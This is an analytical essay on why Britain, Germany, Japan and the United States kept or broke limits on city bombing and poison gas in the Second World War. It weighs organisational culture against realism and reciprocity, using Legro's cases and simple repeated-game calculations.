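On 14 May, the day before the British authorization, German bombers devastated Rotterdam. Early reports put the casualties at 30,000, but the bombing killed about 980 people. Sallagar and the British official historians argue that this attack triggered the cabinet's decision. Ministers believed that Hitler had abandoned all restraint and that British cities would be next.

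Overy finds that the cabinet never mentioned Rotterdam in its discussions about bombing Germany. The first British raid came three days before Rotterdam, and the cabinet had approved the attack on oil and rail targets the day before it. Sallagar relied mainly on secondary sources and concedes that the British would eventually have started anyway, so Overy's account is more convincing.

The bombing of Warsaw is an even weaker explanation, because it happened in September 1939 and British ministers waited eight months. Overy regards the German air campaign in Poland as close support for the army, according to the Times Higher Education review of *The Bombing War*, the British edition of his book. But in October 1939 the chief of the air staff, Cyril Newall, told the commander of the British bombers in France that German actions in Poland had released them from the rules. The Chamberlain government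 did not act on this argument.

Overy, like many historians, gives most weight to the crisis in France. In the model of repeated dealings, such a crisis undermines restraint. A government that expects defeat within weeks cares less about the next period, which lowers δ. It also gains less from a limit under which it is losing, which lowers R. With the earlier figures, if R falls from 3 to 2, the minimum δ needed to keep the limit rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

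Ministers hoped that Germany would send its bombers against Britain and pull its fighters back to defend the Ruhr, which would relieve the armies in France, but Germany did neither. A scholarly article, *The Royal Air Force in the Battle of France*, concludes that the RAF made little difference to the outcome.

The crisis doesn't explain why anyone expected so much from so small a force. In April Portal, by then head of Bomber Command, had estimated that it could drop 100 tons of bombs in the first week of a campaign and only 30 in the third. He estimated that after two weeks it could fly 36 sorties (flights by single aircraft) a day. Air Ministry planners thought that knocking out the Ruhr would take between 1,000 and 4,000 sorties, which at Portal's rate would have required between four weeks and nearly four months. The planners also assumed that bombs would land on average within 75 yards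 of the target from low level and 300 yards from high altitude. Nobody had verified these figures in combat.

The air staff's next orders seem inconsistent with the aim of saving France. On 19 May it reserved the medium bombers for attacks on Germany. On 30 May, as the front collapsed, it told Bomber Command to stop all direct support for the land battle and concentrate on German industry. Heavy losses were part of the reason. On 14 May the Germans had shot down about 40 of the 71 light bombers attacking the river crossings at Sedan. But the RAF had bought poor aircraft for supporting ground troops and had barely planned for it. These choices helped make bombing Germany look like the better use of the force.

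Realism therefore explains why ministers were ready to try something drastic, but the RAF's beliefs better explain why they chose bombing. According to *Airpower in 20th Century*, the concept of a bombing war had existed long before the crisis.

### From a stray raid to the Blitz

The remaining limits disappeared gradually. On 4 June the Air Ministry allowed attacks on military targets "in the widest sense", including factories and power supplies, although it still prohibited the intentional killing of civilians. In July pilots who could not find their main target were allowed to choose another. Portal had told the ministry that a high percentage of bombs dropped at night would miss in any case.

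Churchill now had great hopes for bombing. On 8 July he wrote that he saw no way to defeat Hitler without an "absolutely devastating, exterminating attack by very heavy bombers". On 20 July he showed interest in being able to bomb Berlin if Germany bombed London, and gave 1 September as a planning date.

Germany had not yet attacked London deliberately. On 1 August Hitler ordered the Luftwaffe to defeat the RAF by every available means, according to RUSI's *The Battle of Britain*, but he still forbade attacks on London. On the night of 24 August, twelve German bombers heading for aircraft factories and oil refineries about 20 miles east of London missed them and bombed the city instead. They caused light damage and killed four people. Hitler was furious and had the crews sent to the infantry, a far harsher punishment than Lemp received for sinking the Athenia.

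Churchill demanded retaliation the next day, and about 100 bombers set out for Berlin. Legro argues that Britain had good reason to suspect an accident, because twelve aircraft were too few to open an assault on a capital. The July date also suggests that Churchill wanted to bomb Berlin whatever Germany did, but this evidence is ambiguous because his stated purpose was to answer an attack on London.

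George Quester, a political scientist, suggested that Churchill bombed Berlin to provoke Hitler into attacking London instead of the airfields of the RAF's fighter force, which the Luftwaffe was wearing down. The turn to London did take pressure off the airfields, as Air & Space Forces Magazine points out, but Churchill probably didn't plan this. Legro finds little direct evidence that he did, and cites Sallagar's observation that the fighter force was in much less trouble on 24 August than it would be two weeks later. Churchill had also been interested in bombing Berlin since July, before the attacks on the airfields had become serious.

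On 4 September Hitler publicly threatened to raze British cities. On 7 September the Luftwaffe made a massive raid on the London docks, and it went on attacking the city almost without a break for three months. Historians disagree about how much the Berlin raids had to do with this:

- OUPblog describes the first raid as the last stage in softening up southern England before a landing planned for 15 September.
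- Dickinson (2019), an article on the bombing war, attributes the switch from airfields to cities to poor analysis of intelligence.
- Sallagar thinks that Hitler wanted a way out of the invasion plan. Repeated delays had exposed him to ridicule, and destroying London might force Britain to settle without a landing. The raids on Berlin gave him an excuse.

None of these accounts fits simple reciprocity, because Germany ignored nearly four months of British raids and then answered a few small attacks on Berlin with an enormous campaign. Prestige may have made Berlin different from the Ruhr, but Hitler's situation had also changed, because Britain had refused to make peace and he could not safely invade. The Luftwaffe's culture does not explain the escalation either, since its priorities had not shifted between May and September.

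Which side broke restraint first depends on which limit is meant. Sallagar holds that Germany began indiscriminate bombing on 7 September, although he agrees that Britain had removed an important barrier in May. The limit the two sides shared in 1939 was on attacks that put civilians at risk in each other's cities, and Britain broke that one first. Britain went further on 30 October, when it directed Bomber Command to cause heavy destruction in large towns to show the German population what bombing could do.

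### Assuming that the rival thinks as one does

Before the war, British airmen thought that an air force should strike at the enemy's cities. They assumed that the Luftwaffe agreed and that Germany would attempt a knockout blow from the air. Sallagar notes that such a blow fitted British doctrine, but that Germany could not deliver one until it had captured bases in France and the Low Countries.

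A cautious government would have prepared for bombing whatever it thought of German doctrine, so planning for the worst does not necessarily show that it misread the enemy. The RAF's reaction to the Polish campaign is better evidence of error. According to Overy, the RAF understood that German bombers in Poland had attacked military targets in support of the army, but preferred to assume that they had bombed indiscriminately.

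The assumption then became a reason to attack. In the cabinet discussion of 15 May, Hugh Dowding, who commanded the RAF's fighters, argued for bombing Germany because the Germans would sooner or later bomb British cities anyway. Overy calls this kind of argument preemptive retaliation. Fear of German bombers was a good reason to build fighters and shelters, but a poor reason to start an exchange of bombing that Britain expected to lose.

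German leaders made the opposite mistake. They saw little to gain from scattered attacks on the Ruhr, so they could easily believe that the British had not meant them. The evidence for Hitler's own view is thin, resting on one general's later recollection. But if that recollection is right, both governments judged ambiguous raids by their own ideas of how to win. Only the British error made war over cities more likely, since the German one favored restraint.

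Sallagar describes a related mistake about reprisals. British leaders thought of a reprisal as a response roughly equal to the offense and expected Hitler to see it the same way, but the assault on London showed that he did not. The assault also appeared to confirm what the RAF had predicted, and the standard British account soon became that Germany had started the bombing.

### Why ministers overruled the airmen in 1937 but not in 1940

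In 1937 Thomas Inskip, a civilian and the new minister for the coordination of defense, rejected the RAF's preferred strategy of winning by a knockout blow. He told the RAF that its job was not to deliver such a blow but "to prevent the Germans from knocking us out". From then until the war, most of the money went to fighters, the air defense network and civil defense. His decision was an important reason Britain had the fighters that defended it in 1940.

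Organizational salience helps to explain the difference. Britain was at peace, so Inskip had time, and the question was mainly how to divide a budget, which ministers do every year. The airmen were also not his only source of advice. The other services wanted support from the air, and a number of senior RAF officers agreed that the force needed a better balance. Even the frightening estimates of what bombers could do worked against the RAF, because ministers responded by spending on defense against them.

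In May 1940 the War Cabinet had four days to decide whether to bomb Germany, so ministers had little chance to check the forecasts of what bombing would achieve. The chiefs of staff had long supported bombing in an emergency, and even Dowding, the commander with the most to lose from German retaliation, was in favor. In late March the chiefs of staff had judged Bomber Command too weak to achieve anything in the near future. By 25 May the bombers had not improved, but Britain had fewer alternatives, and the chiefs advised that a combination of economic pressure, bombing and revolt in the occupied countries might defeat Germany.

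Salience cannot fully explain the change, because ministers had also restrained the RAF for the first eight months of the war. Senior airmen lobbied throughout that time to attack the Ruhr. In early May Trenchard, by then retired, told Portal that bombing would probably have ended the war already. Chamberlain would not allow the attacks, and his replacement by Churchill is an obvious rival explanation.

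Scholars disagree about how far the RAF had to persuade Churchill. Legro presents him as a skeptic whose opinion followed the air force's advice, and notes that at the end of the First World War he doubted that terrorizing civilians could bring victory. Overy points out that in 1917 Churchill was a prominent supporter of long-range bombing against German industry, and that he later helped the RAF remain independent. Gilbert's *Churchill and Bombing Policy* (2021) adds that in 1918 he planned to buy 3,000 American aircraft engines, particularly for bombing Germany. Churchill could consistently favor attacks on factories and doubt the value of terror, but he clearly did not oppose bombing in general.

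Churchill probably changed his mind in May too quickly for RAF persuasion to be the cause. On 7 May he objected to unrestricted bombing because Germany had the stronger air force, and by 12 May he was ready to permit it, although the balance in the air had not improved. The German invasion and his appointment as prime minister are better explanations for the change.

The air force's influence is easier to see in June and July, when Churchill's confidence in bombing echoed the chiefs' advice and optimistic reports from RAF intelligence. The Irish Times' *Wreaking havoc from the skies over Europe*, a review of Overy's work, emphasizes that Churchill had few other ways to fight Germany after the army's evacuation from Dunkirk. But Legro points out that Britain could also have used its bombers against the German invasion preparations or in the battle at sea. The RAF did attack the invasion ports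 that summer, but it also kept spreading its small force over oil plants, aircraft factories and power stations in Germany.

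## Poison gas, stockpiled but withheld, 1939 to 1945

The Washington conference of 1921–22 put a ban on gas into the same treaty as its submarine rules, but the treaty never took effect. Governments took up the ban again in 1925, at a League of Nations conference in Geneva on the arms trade. The resulting Geneva Protocol prohibited the use in war of poisonous gases and similar materials, and of bacteriological weapons.

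Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, explains that the Protocol was a contract between its parties. If one of them used gas, its enemy could lawfully reply in kind. The ban did not apply in a war against a country that had not joined, or against a colony or an insurgent group, and it left every country free to develop, make and store gas. In effect, the parties promised only not to use gas first. Britain and Germany repeated that promise to each other when war began in 1939, but the United States and Japan had not joined the Protocol.

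### What each side had ready

*The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971), a history by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), shows that Germany began the war with a much larger stock of gas than the other powers. Two American estimates put its total output at 62,000 and 70,000 tons. But its factories ran on average at only 10 to 12 percent of capacity, and much of what they made stayed in bulk storage instead of going into shells and bombs. Germany also had nerve agents, which the Allies lacked and which kill in far smaller doses than the gases of the First World War. Other countries' stocks started to grow quickly only in about 1941, as governments reacted to signs that their enemies were preparing.

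British and German officers thought gas could be useful. According to Legro, a British review in July 1939 predicted that chemical troops would do more in the next war than in the last. After trials that December, British officers concluded that they had a weapon of great potential value. Hermann Ochsner, who commanded Germany's chemical troops, thought gas favored the attacker, who could prepare in secret and choose the time and place. Both sides had weapons, plans and trained troops, and surprise brought an advantage. Structural organization theory and the security dilemma both predict that a gas war would start easily in these conditions.

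### Why the armies disliked gas

The British Army neglected gas only partly because it resented civilian chemists and special gas companies. Legro describes the army as a loose collection of regiments that officers valued as a refuge from social and technical change. The Director of Artillery was responsible for gas, but artillerymen seemed to care more about their horses than their equipment. The army also had no single war to plan for, which made it hard to develop a weapon whose effects depended on local weather and terrain.

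Gas suited the RAF's ideas about bombing better, but the army controlled its development. When spending on gas would have left less money for explosive and incendiary bombs, the RAF was willing to do without gas. In 1942 Hugh Dowding, the former head of RAF Fighter Command, wrote in a draft article that Britain should drop mustard gas on Germany. The chiefs of staff made him delete the sentence.

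German officers were skeptical of gas even in the First World War, although Germany made the first large gas attack, at Ypres in April 1915. They agreed to try it because it might end the deadlock in the trenches. It did not, and it slowed their own troops and let official chemists interfere in military affairs. By 1939 the army planned to win by breaking through with tanks and encircling the enemy. Gas equipment would have clogged the supply lines, and gas casualties needed intensive care. Attacking with gas also required central control, but the German army let junior commanders decide how to carry out their orders.

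This explanation fits the German victories of 1939 to 1941 well but the later years less well. Gas slows an advance and so can help a defender, and by 1944 Germany was defending on every front.

The Soviet army is harder to judge because Legro's article examines British and German beliefs about gas but not Soviet ones. Soviet doctrine before the war also called for fast, deep offensives, so the same objections about supply and movement may have applied. But in 1941 the Soviet Union was retreating from armored attacks, which gas can slow, and it had factories to make gas. It had a strong military reason to use gas that year, so a dislike based on offensive doctrine can't fully explain why it didn't. Fear of German retaliation is at least as plausible an explanation.

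### Incidents that could have ended restraint

In September 1939, Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas and killed or injured several German soldiers. The German military assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered it. Legro thinks this assumption was based more on hope than on analysis, and Ochsner later called the finding a great relief. Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident for propaganda, apparently because he feared that publicity might start a gas war.

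In the summer of 1941, German commanders received five reports that Soviet forces had used gas, one involving a bomber, two involving artillery and two involving armored vehicles. Twelve German soldiers had mustard gas wounds. The high command decided that it did not have enough objective evidence, conceded that Soviet forces had perhaps dropped a single gas bomb, and did nothing more. That July the Soviet government published its own accusation, based on a captured German manual on gas attacks. Germany's official news agency quickly replied that the manual was only a training guide, which the Protocol allowed, and warned that Germany would answer any Soviet use of gas.

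The worst accident came in December 1943, when German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari. They hit the *John Harvey*, an American supply ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in case the Allies needed to retaliate. The mustard contaminated the harbor, where many sailors were in the water, and clouds of it drifted over the town. The raid killed about 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers, many of them through the gas. The Allies censored mail and let doctors describe the wounds only in general terms. When it became clear the secret would come out, their military chiefs prepared a statement that the Allies would use gas only if the enemy used it first.

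Legro contrasts the Allies' handling of the gas release at Bari with Churchill's response to the stray bombs on London in August 1940. The comparison is weak because the gas at Bari was American, so the Allies could hardly present it as a German attack, and publicity would have revealed that they had brought gas close to the front.

A gas release at Anzio, on the Italian coast, in early 1944 would be better evidence. A German shell hit an Allied depot containing chemical munitions, and a cloud of gas drifted toward the German lines. The Allied commander quickly told his German counterpart that it was an accident. The German commander believed him, although he would have been at a serious disadvantage if this had been a lie. But Legro takes the story from Lord Ritchie-Calder, who had directed political warfare at the Foreign Office, and it appeared in a book published more than twenty years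 later.

British officials also suppressed reports about gas that were unrelated to accidents. In late 1940 they heard that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia, and the British commander in the Middle East wanted to threaten retaliation. The War Office refused because it doubted that Britain could or would carry out the threat, and it feared that an empty threat would encourage Germany. If Italy did use gas, Britain would keep quiet about it. In 1942 Churchill promised Stalin that the Allies would use gas against Germany if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. The chiefs of staff were alarmed, partly because they could not check a Soviet report of a gas attack.

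All of this is strong evidence against structural organization theory, because soldiers who had gas and plans to use it repeatedly tried to prevent a gas war. It is much weaker evidence that they acted from dislike rather than fear, since an officer who fears a gas attack has the same reasons to hide reports as one who thinks gas is useless.

Legro uses British policy on Japan to try to separate the effect of culture from the fear of gas attack. In 1942 the army preferred to ignore strong evidence that Japan was using gas in China, because retaliating might have led to gas attacks on India. By 1944 India was no longer in danger, but the chiefs of staff still would not accept the evidence. Legro sees this as a sign of culture. However, the chiefs still had good reason to be afraid. They gave that answer on 28 June 1944, three weeks after the Normandy landings, when a gas war in Asia could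 have spread to crowded beaches and supply ports in France.

### British plans for using gas first

Britain planned to break the Protocol. On 15 June 1940 Sir John Dill, the head of the British Army, sent the other military chiefs a memorandum called "The Use of Gas in Home Defence". According to The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, Dill argued that if Germany invaded, Britain should use gas whether or not the Germans did.

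Dill's proposal is a problem for the cultural theory because he headed a service that supposedly disliked gas. It also shows that Britain's promise had limits. Realism explains his change of mind much better than culture does, because troops coming ashore are unusually vulnerable to gas and Britain had just lost most of its army's equipment in France. Germany never invaded, so nobody knows whether Britain would have carried out the plan, but British restraint in 1940 depended partly on there being no invasion.

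In the summer of 1944 Churchill pressed for the use of gas. Germany began attacking London with V-1 flying bombs in June, and British officials considered gassing the launching sites. They rejected the idea because it would have diverted aircraft from the invasion of France. Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied supreme commander, firmly opposed it.

On 6 July Churchill asked his military advisers for a full study of gas warfare. He warned that it might be weeks or months before he asked them "to drench Germany with poison gas" (Harris and Paxman, 2011, *Churchill's plans 'to drench Germany with poison gas' and anthrax*). If Britain did it, he wanted to do it "100%". He also believed that only fear of retaliation had kept Germany from using gas.

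Julian Lewis' *Churchill and Gas Warfare* (2013) describes the reply of 26 July, which left out moral considerations, as Churchill had asked, and concluded on military grounds that starting a gas war would do Britain more harm than good. Three days later Churchill wrote that he was "not at all convinced", but he gave way.

Legro emphasizes the influence of the RAF, which led the chiefs of staff in these decisions and did not want to carry gas in place of explosive and incendiary bombs. Its officers considered those bombs proven, although the campaign against German cities was not working as they had intended. This is the cultural theory's best evidence from Britain, because the prime minister wanted to escalate and the services, which had a different idea of how to win, prevailed.

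Yet the military situation also favored restraint. In July 1944 the Allies were winning and had the most to lose from anything that slowed their advance. British planners saw a possible use for gas if the armies stalled in Italy or France. Dill had wanted to use gas in 1940, when Britain was close to defeat. A stable dislike of gas explains why his successors refused it in 1944, but not why they differed from him.

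### Germany in defeat

In June 1944 Germany faced the situation Dill had planned for, an enemy landing on beaches it held. Omar Bradley, who commanded the American ground forces, wrote in his memoirs that the Americans could have lost their foothold on Omaha Beach to even a light sprinkling of persistent gas. The head of the US Army's Chemical Warfare Service thought heavy gas attacks might have delayed the invasion by six months. Germany used no gas in Normandy, though SIPRI mentions reports that it issued orders to do so and then withdrew them.

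Later that year some Nazi leaders wanted to use gas. At the Nuremberg trials Albert Speer, the armaments minister, named Robert Ley, Joseph Goebbels and Martin Bormann as its main advocates. Ley had told him that Hitler had to use the new nerve agents. Hitler had always rejected gas warfare, but at one conference he suggested that gas might stop the Soviet advance and that Britain and the United States would accept its use for this purpose. None of the generals agreed, and he dropped the subject. After Allied bombers destroyed Dresden in February 1945, Goebbels demanded nerve gas attacks on the British, again without success.

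Speer also said he had diverted raw materials from the gas factories. He was on trial for his life, so he had an obvious interest in presenting himself as a moderating influence. His account of the generals is easier to believe, since other evidence shows that the German military was trying hard to avoid a gas war. In the last months of the war, it used scarce transport to move gas stocks out of the enemy's path, because destroying them might have released gas that the Allies could mistake for an attack. On 18 April 1945 an accident at a depot contaminated the surrounding 20 kilometers. The military then wanted to stop moving the stocks and tell the Allies where they were. Hitler refused, but the Allies did not retaliate.

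Fear of retaliation is the simplest explanation for German restraint. In a wartime assessment reproduced by History Commons, British intelligence gave particular weight to Allied air superiority and also expected a gas war to drive away Germany's smaller allies, whose forces were badly equipped for one. In January 1945 Churchill told Parliament that Britain could quickly inflict "tenfold retaliation", and that this threat, not moral scruple, had so far kept Germany from using gas (Hansard, 1945). Churchill was making a threat as well as giving an explanation, so his statement is poor evidence of German motives. But by 1944 Allied bombers could reach almost any German city, while Germany had few ways to strike back.

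A mistaken belief about Allied nerve agents may have strengthened this fear. By the usual account, Otto Ambros, a chemist at the company IG Farben, told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies could probably make nerve agents too, and in larger quantities. He pointed out that chemists had published work on related compounds before the war. The Allies had no such weapons and learned about Germany's only when they captured some at the end of the war. This account comes largely from what Ambros said afterwards, and it can't explain German restraint before 1943. Ley and Goebbels also talked about nerve gas as though it were a German advantage, so not every Nazi leader shared the mistake. Even without nerve agents, the Allies' mustard gas and superior air force would have been enough to deter Germany.

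Lack of readiness also helped prevent the use of gas at first. SIPRI finds that early in the war most countries had too few chemical weapons for a sustained campaign and had shown little interest in acquiring them. Culture was partly responsible, since armies that disliked gas had spent little on it. By 1944 lack of readiness was a weaker constraint, although a shortage of shell casings still limited how much of its gas Germany could use.

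Culture still adds something to deterrence as an explanation of the German case. Ley, Goebbels and the generals faced the same Allied bombers, but Ley and Goebbels wanted to use gas and the generals opposed it. The generals may simply have thought harder about the consequences, but they still opposed gas after their old objection, that it interfered with rapid attack, had largely disappeared.

### Japan and an enemy that could not retaliate

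In the model of repeated dealings, dislike of gas and fear of retaliation lower different payoffs. Officers who see little use for gas expect to gain little from using it first, which lowers T. If T falls from 5 to 3.2 while R stays at 3 and P at 1, the minimum δ falls from 0.5 to about 0.09, and almost any government would keep the limit. Officers who fear retaliation expect a gas war to be terrible, which lowers P. If P falls to −5 while T stays at 5, the minimum δ falls to 0.2. Both changes make restraint likely, so we can't tell from the war between Britain and Germany which mattered more.

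The two explanations give different predictions when the enemy has no gas. A country that breaks the limit then faces no retaliation in kind, so any T above R is reason enough to do so. Only dislike of the weapon, a moral objection or some outside penalty would hold it back.

Japan's army began secretly making gas in 1929 on the island of Okunoshima and used it extensively in its war against China, according to *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China*. China complained to the League of Nations in 1937 about gas attacks on defenseless troops and civilians, but Japan faced no serious consequences.

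Japanese policy changed when the possible opponents changed. *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare* (2005), a history book excerpt on the blog Far Outliers, reports that Emperor Hirohito approved a request in July 1940 to let the commander in southern China use gas. A year later the army moved into southern French Indochina, and its chief of staff explicitly prohibited gas there. According to the excerpt, the leadership presumably feared retaliation by the Western powers. The excerpt includes no surviving statement of that reason, but it is hard to think of a better one. The same army had the same weapon in both places, so its culture cannot explain why gas was allowed in one and prohibited in the other.

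Japan's later behavior also fits deterrence. Walter Grunden's chapter in *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (edited by Friedrich, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2017) cites the postwar interrogation of Akiyama Kinsei, who had run the army's gas warfare school. Akiyama said President Roosevelt's threat of massive retaliation had probably kept gas attacks from spreading across the Pacific. Hideki Tojo, Japan's wartime prime minister, gave a similar answer. Prisoners may tell their captors what they want to hear, but the army's orders support these accounts. In the summer of 1944, the army recalled gas munitions to the rear so that isolated units could not use them in desperation and provoke the United States. When the army's staff asked to use gas in the battle for the Mariana Islands, Tojo refused.

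Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936 follows the same pattern. Italy had joined the Protocol, but Ethiopia had no way to retaliate. Victims without gas had much less protection. Legro's comparison of Britain and Germany leaves these wars out, which makes culture look more important than it was, because both armies disliked gas but also faced enemies that could use it on them.

### The American decision and the taboo

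The United States is the main exception to that pattern. It had not joined the Protocol, and it could have argued that even the Protocol's rules allowed it to use gas, because Japan had already used gas against China, an American ally. After heavy American losses in the capture of Tarawa in November 1943, William Porter, the head of the Chemical Warfare Service, asked to use gas against Japanese troops in fortified positions. Roosevelt and the military chiefs refused, mainly because Germany might then use gas against the coming invasion of Europe. *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II*, an article by the historian John Ellis van Courtland Moon, argues more broadly that American gas policy reflected the needs of the alliance.

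Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed this danger. Japan had far less gas than the United States and almost no means of reaching American cities. Many Americans had died clearing caves and tunnels on Iwo Jima and Okinawa, and George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, now proposed using gas against Japan. The Chemical Warfare Service estimated that bombing Japanese cities with gas could cause five or ten million casualties. According to Grunden, who follows Moon, Marshall's proposal failed on "moral and policy grounds".

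Fear of retaliation is a poor explanation for that refusal, and so is military dislike of gas, since the army's most senior officer was in favor. The best remaining explanation comes from the political scientist Richard Price's *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*. Price argues that people came to see gas as a separate kind of weapon that civilized countries should not use against each other, and that neither its cruelty nor its military value fully accounts for this. The stigma discouraged armies from preparing for gas warfare and made leaders treat even a small use as a major step.

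Other evidence supports the idea that gas had a special status. In 1920 military experts advising the League of Nations judged gas cruel, but no crueler than some other weapons when armies used it only on soldiers. Legro notes that the Allies accepted burning Japanese soldiers in caves with flamethrowers, while some still considered it illegitimate to gas them there. If cruelty had been the reason for avoiding gas, flamethrowers should have been off limits too.

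Despite the taboo, Japan used gas in China and Italy used it in Ethiopia, while Dill proposed using it and Churchill asked for it. The taboo also did not reflect a general German aversion to killing people with gas, since Germany was murdering Jews in gas chambers throughout the later years of the war. The American case is an incomplete test of restraint. Moon points out that the United States was never ready for a gas war in the Pacific, and SIPRI finds that by the summer of 1945 American leaders had become less unwilling to start one. Planners were still considering gas for the invasion of Japan when the atomic bombs ended the war.

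## How well culture and rival behavior predict the wartime outcomes

Legro's wider study of the war compares the theories across eight cases, each covering one country's conduct under one limit. Britain and Germany account for three cases each, and the other two are the United States on submarine warfare and the Soviet Union on gas.

The cultural predictions in the table are based on how each country's armed services preferred to fight. The realist predictions assume that a country would break a limit if, with the forces it had, it could expect to gain more than its enemy from unrestricted fighting. Some realists would fill in a few of these cells differently. A country that dropped a limit only after its rival did counts as keeping it.

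| Case | Culture predicts | Realism predicts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, submarines | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps, then follows Germany |
| Germany, submarines | Breaks | Keeps | Breaks first |
| United States, submarines | Keeps | Breaks | Breaks first |
| Britain, bombing | Breaks | Keeps | Breaks first |
| Germany, bombing | Keeps | Breaks | Keeps, then follows Britain |
| Britain, gas | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
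| Germany, gas | Keeps | Breaks | Keeps |
| Soviet Union, gas | Keeps | Breaks | Keeps |

The realist entries are based on the military situation in each case. Germany had too few U-boats in 1939 to expect much from them, while Japan could hardly fight without imported oil. Germany was stronger than Britain in the air and had more gas. The Soviet Union could have used gas to slow German tanks.

Culture correctly predicts the outcome in seven cases and realism in three. But guessing every time that the country would keep its restraint would be correct in five, so culture improves on that guess by two cases.

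A calculation that is not Legro's shows how easily luck could produce that advantage. Culture predicted that two countries would break a limit, and both were among the three that did. Of the 28 possible pairs of cases among the eight, only three consist entirely of actual breakers. A theory that chose two cases at random would therefore do as well as culture with probability 3/28, or about 11 percent. If culture had also predicted the American break, the probability would have been 1/56, or about 2 percent.

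Realism's low score is even weaker evidence against it. Realism predicted that restraint would break down in four cases, and it was right about one. Picking four cases at random would produce a score that low or lower half the time.

The 11 percent figure is also too favorable to culture, because it assumes that the eight cases are independent. They come from one war, and the countries were reacting to each other. Britain and Germany each kept their gas in storage partly because the other did. Counting the three gas cases as one leaves six cases, three of them breaks, and raises the probability of matching culture's record by luck to 3/15, or 20 percent. Legro also knew how every case had ended when deciding which documents represented each service's dominant view.

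### The separate test on accidents

Legro's 1994 article compares how well a different set of theories predicts accidents. For each of seven cases, Legro records whether each theory predicts an accident or escalation from one. The prediction from culture matches the outcome in all seven. Structural organization theory predicts an accident or escalation every time and is right in three. Friction and the security dilemma are each right in two of the six cases where Legro gives them a prediction.

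Culture correctly predicts which three of the seven cases ended in trouble, and a random choice of three would do the same once in 35 tries. That looks better than culture's record in the wider study, but the test was easier. In one of the three cases, a British submarine sank another, the Oxley, without breaking any limit. If that case is excluded, a random choice of two from the remaining six would be right once in 15 tries.

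Some of the predictions are also uncertain. Legro writes in the text that friction makes escalation equally likely in the submarine cases, but the table lists friction as predicting no escalation by either the U-boat that sank the Athenia or the submarine that spared the Bremen. Friction's score is the same either way.

The larger problem is that this comparison omits realism. Legro argues that a state acting as a single strategist would have no reason to escalate by accident. That justifies leaving realism out when explaining the accidents themselves, but less so when explaining the later decisions about whether to retaliate, which strategic advantage could easily have guided. The perfect score shows that culture does better than three theories of accidents, but it can't show whether culture does better than self-interest.

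### How long rivals took to follow

The table of eight cases has no column for reciprocity because reciprocity predicts the same thing in all of them, that no country will be the first to break a limit. That prediction was wrong for three countries. The rival's behavior can't be used to predict who will go first, because every country's rival is complying until somebody breaks a limit.

A country's expectations about its rival are distinct from the rival's actual behavior. The RAF expected Germany to bomb British cities largely because of its own ideas about air war, so this expectation belongs to the cultural explanation at least as much as to reciprocity.

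Reciprocity does much better after a first break. Britain and Germany each broke one limit first, and in both cases the other country eventually followed. The delays were long:

- Germany ordered attacks without warning on all enemy merchant ships on 17 October 1939. Britain announced its own sink-on-sight policy in the Skagerrak on 8 May 1940, 204 days later.
- British bombers attacked Mönchengladbach on the night of 11 May 1940. Germany began its main assault on London on 7 September, 119 days later.

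These figures depend on which event one counts from. The first delay is 248 days if counted from the sinking of the Athenia. The second falls to 13 days if counted from the British raid on Berlin, which followed the stray bombs on London. A historian who thinks only attacks on capital cities mattered would therefore see quick retaliation where the table shows a delay of months.

A delay makes breaking a limit more attractive. In the model of repeated dealings, the rival retaliates in the next period. Suppose instead that it takes n periods, during which the side that broke the limit goes on receiving T. Keeping the limit then pays only when

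δⁿ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the original figures (T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1) and one-month periods, δ must be at least 0.5 if retaliation comes in the next month. It must be at least 0.84 if retaliation takes four months, roughly Germany's delay in 1940, and at least 0.91 if it takes seven months, roughly Britain's.

Slow retaliation could therefore undermine a limit even between fairly patient governments, but only if the side thinking of breaking it expects the delay. British ministers did not expect one. They feared that German bombers would hit back hard, and they broke the limit anyway. Germany had little to fear from retaliation at sea, however soon it came.

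Both governments delayed following their rival's break until they had their own reasons to act. Britain had found targets off Norway, and Germany had failed to get a peace settlement. The rival's break gave them permission, but their own military situations largely determined when they used it. Two cases are too few to support a general rule about timing.

### Recoding the disputed cases

Historians dispute three of the outcomes in the table, and culture's score depends on them. Changing which country is listed as breaking a limit first usually changes two cells, because the country previously listed first becomes the follower.

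| Coding of the outcomes | Culture | Realism | Always "keeps" |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table above | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Britain broke the submarine limit first | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Germany broke the bombing limit first | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Britain preferred to use gas first | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| All three changes | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The change to the submarine case has the least support. It follows the argument of Dönitz's defenders, although Britain's permission for merchant ships to fire first depended on German conduct. The German navy's training and staff papers are evidence against another reading, that Germany wanted restraint and abandoned it only because of British measures.

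Which country first broke the limit on bombing depends on how broadly the limit is defined. German aircraft had devastated Warsaw in September 1939, though Legro acknowledges a continuing debate over whether Warsaw and Rotterdam were defended cities, and so legitimate targets, or victims of terror raids. If the limit covered civilians anywhere, Germany arguably broke it first, and culture predicts no better than realism or a constant guess. If it covered only British and German cities, Britain broke it first. The second definition fits the comparison better, because the question is how two rivals treated a limit between themselves. But culture's success then depends partly on defining the limit narrowly.

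The coding of the gas case is the most open to revision. Britain kept the limit, since it never acted on Dill's plan to gas an invading army or on Churchill's later interest in gassing Germany. But the theory is about what states preferred, and Britain's preference changed with its military situation. Recoding the outcome to reflect this would lower both culture's score and realism's. A realist could reasonably answer that a country facing invasion was the most likely to want gas, and if the realist prediction were changed too, realism's score would stay at three.

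A fair score for culture is therefore six or seven out of eight. Culture fails to predict the American submarine case under any of these codings.

### Does realism deserve a better score?

The political scientist Michael Desch made the best-known general criticism of this kind of research in his 1998 article *Culture Clash*. He argued that culture is hard to define and measure, and that scholars who describe each culture as unique have trouble predicting anything from it. He also objected to the choice of cases, because a case that fits a cultural theory gives no reason to prefer that theory if realism predicts the same behavior. Desch concluded that culture could supplement realist theories but had not replaced them.

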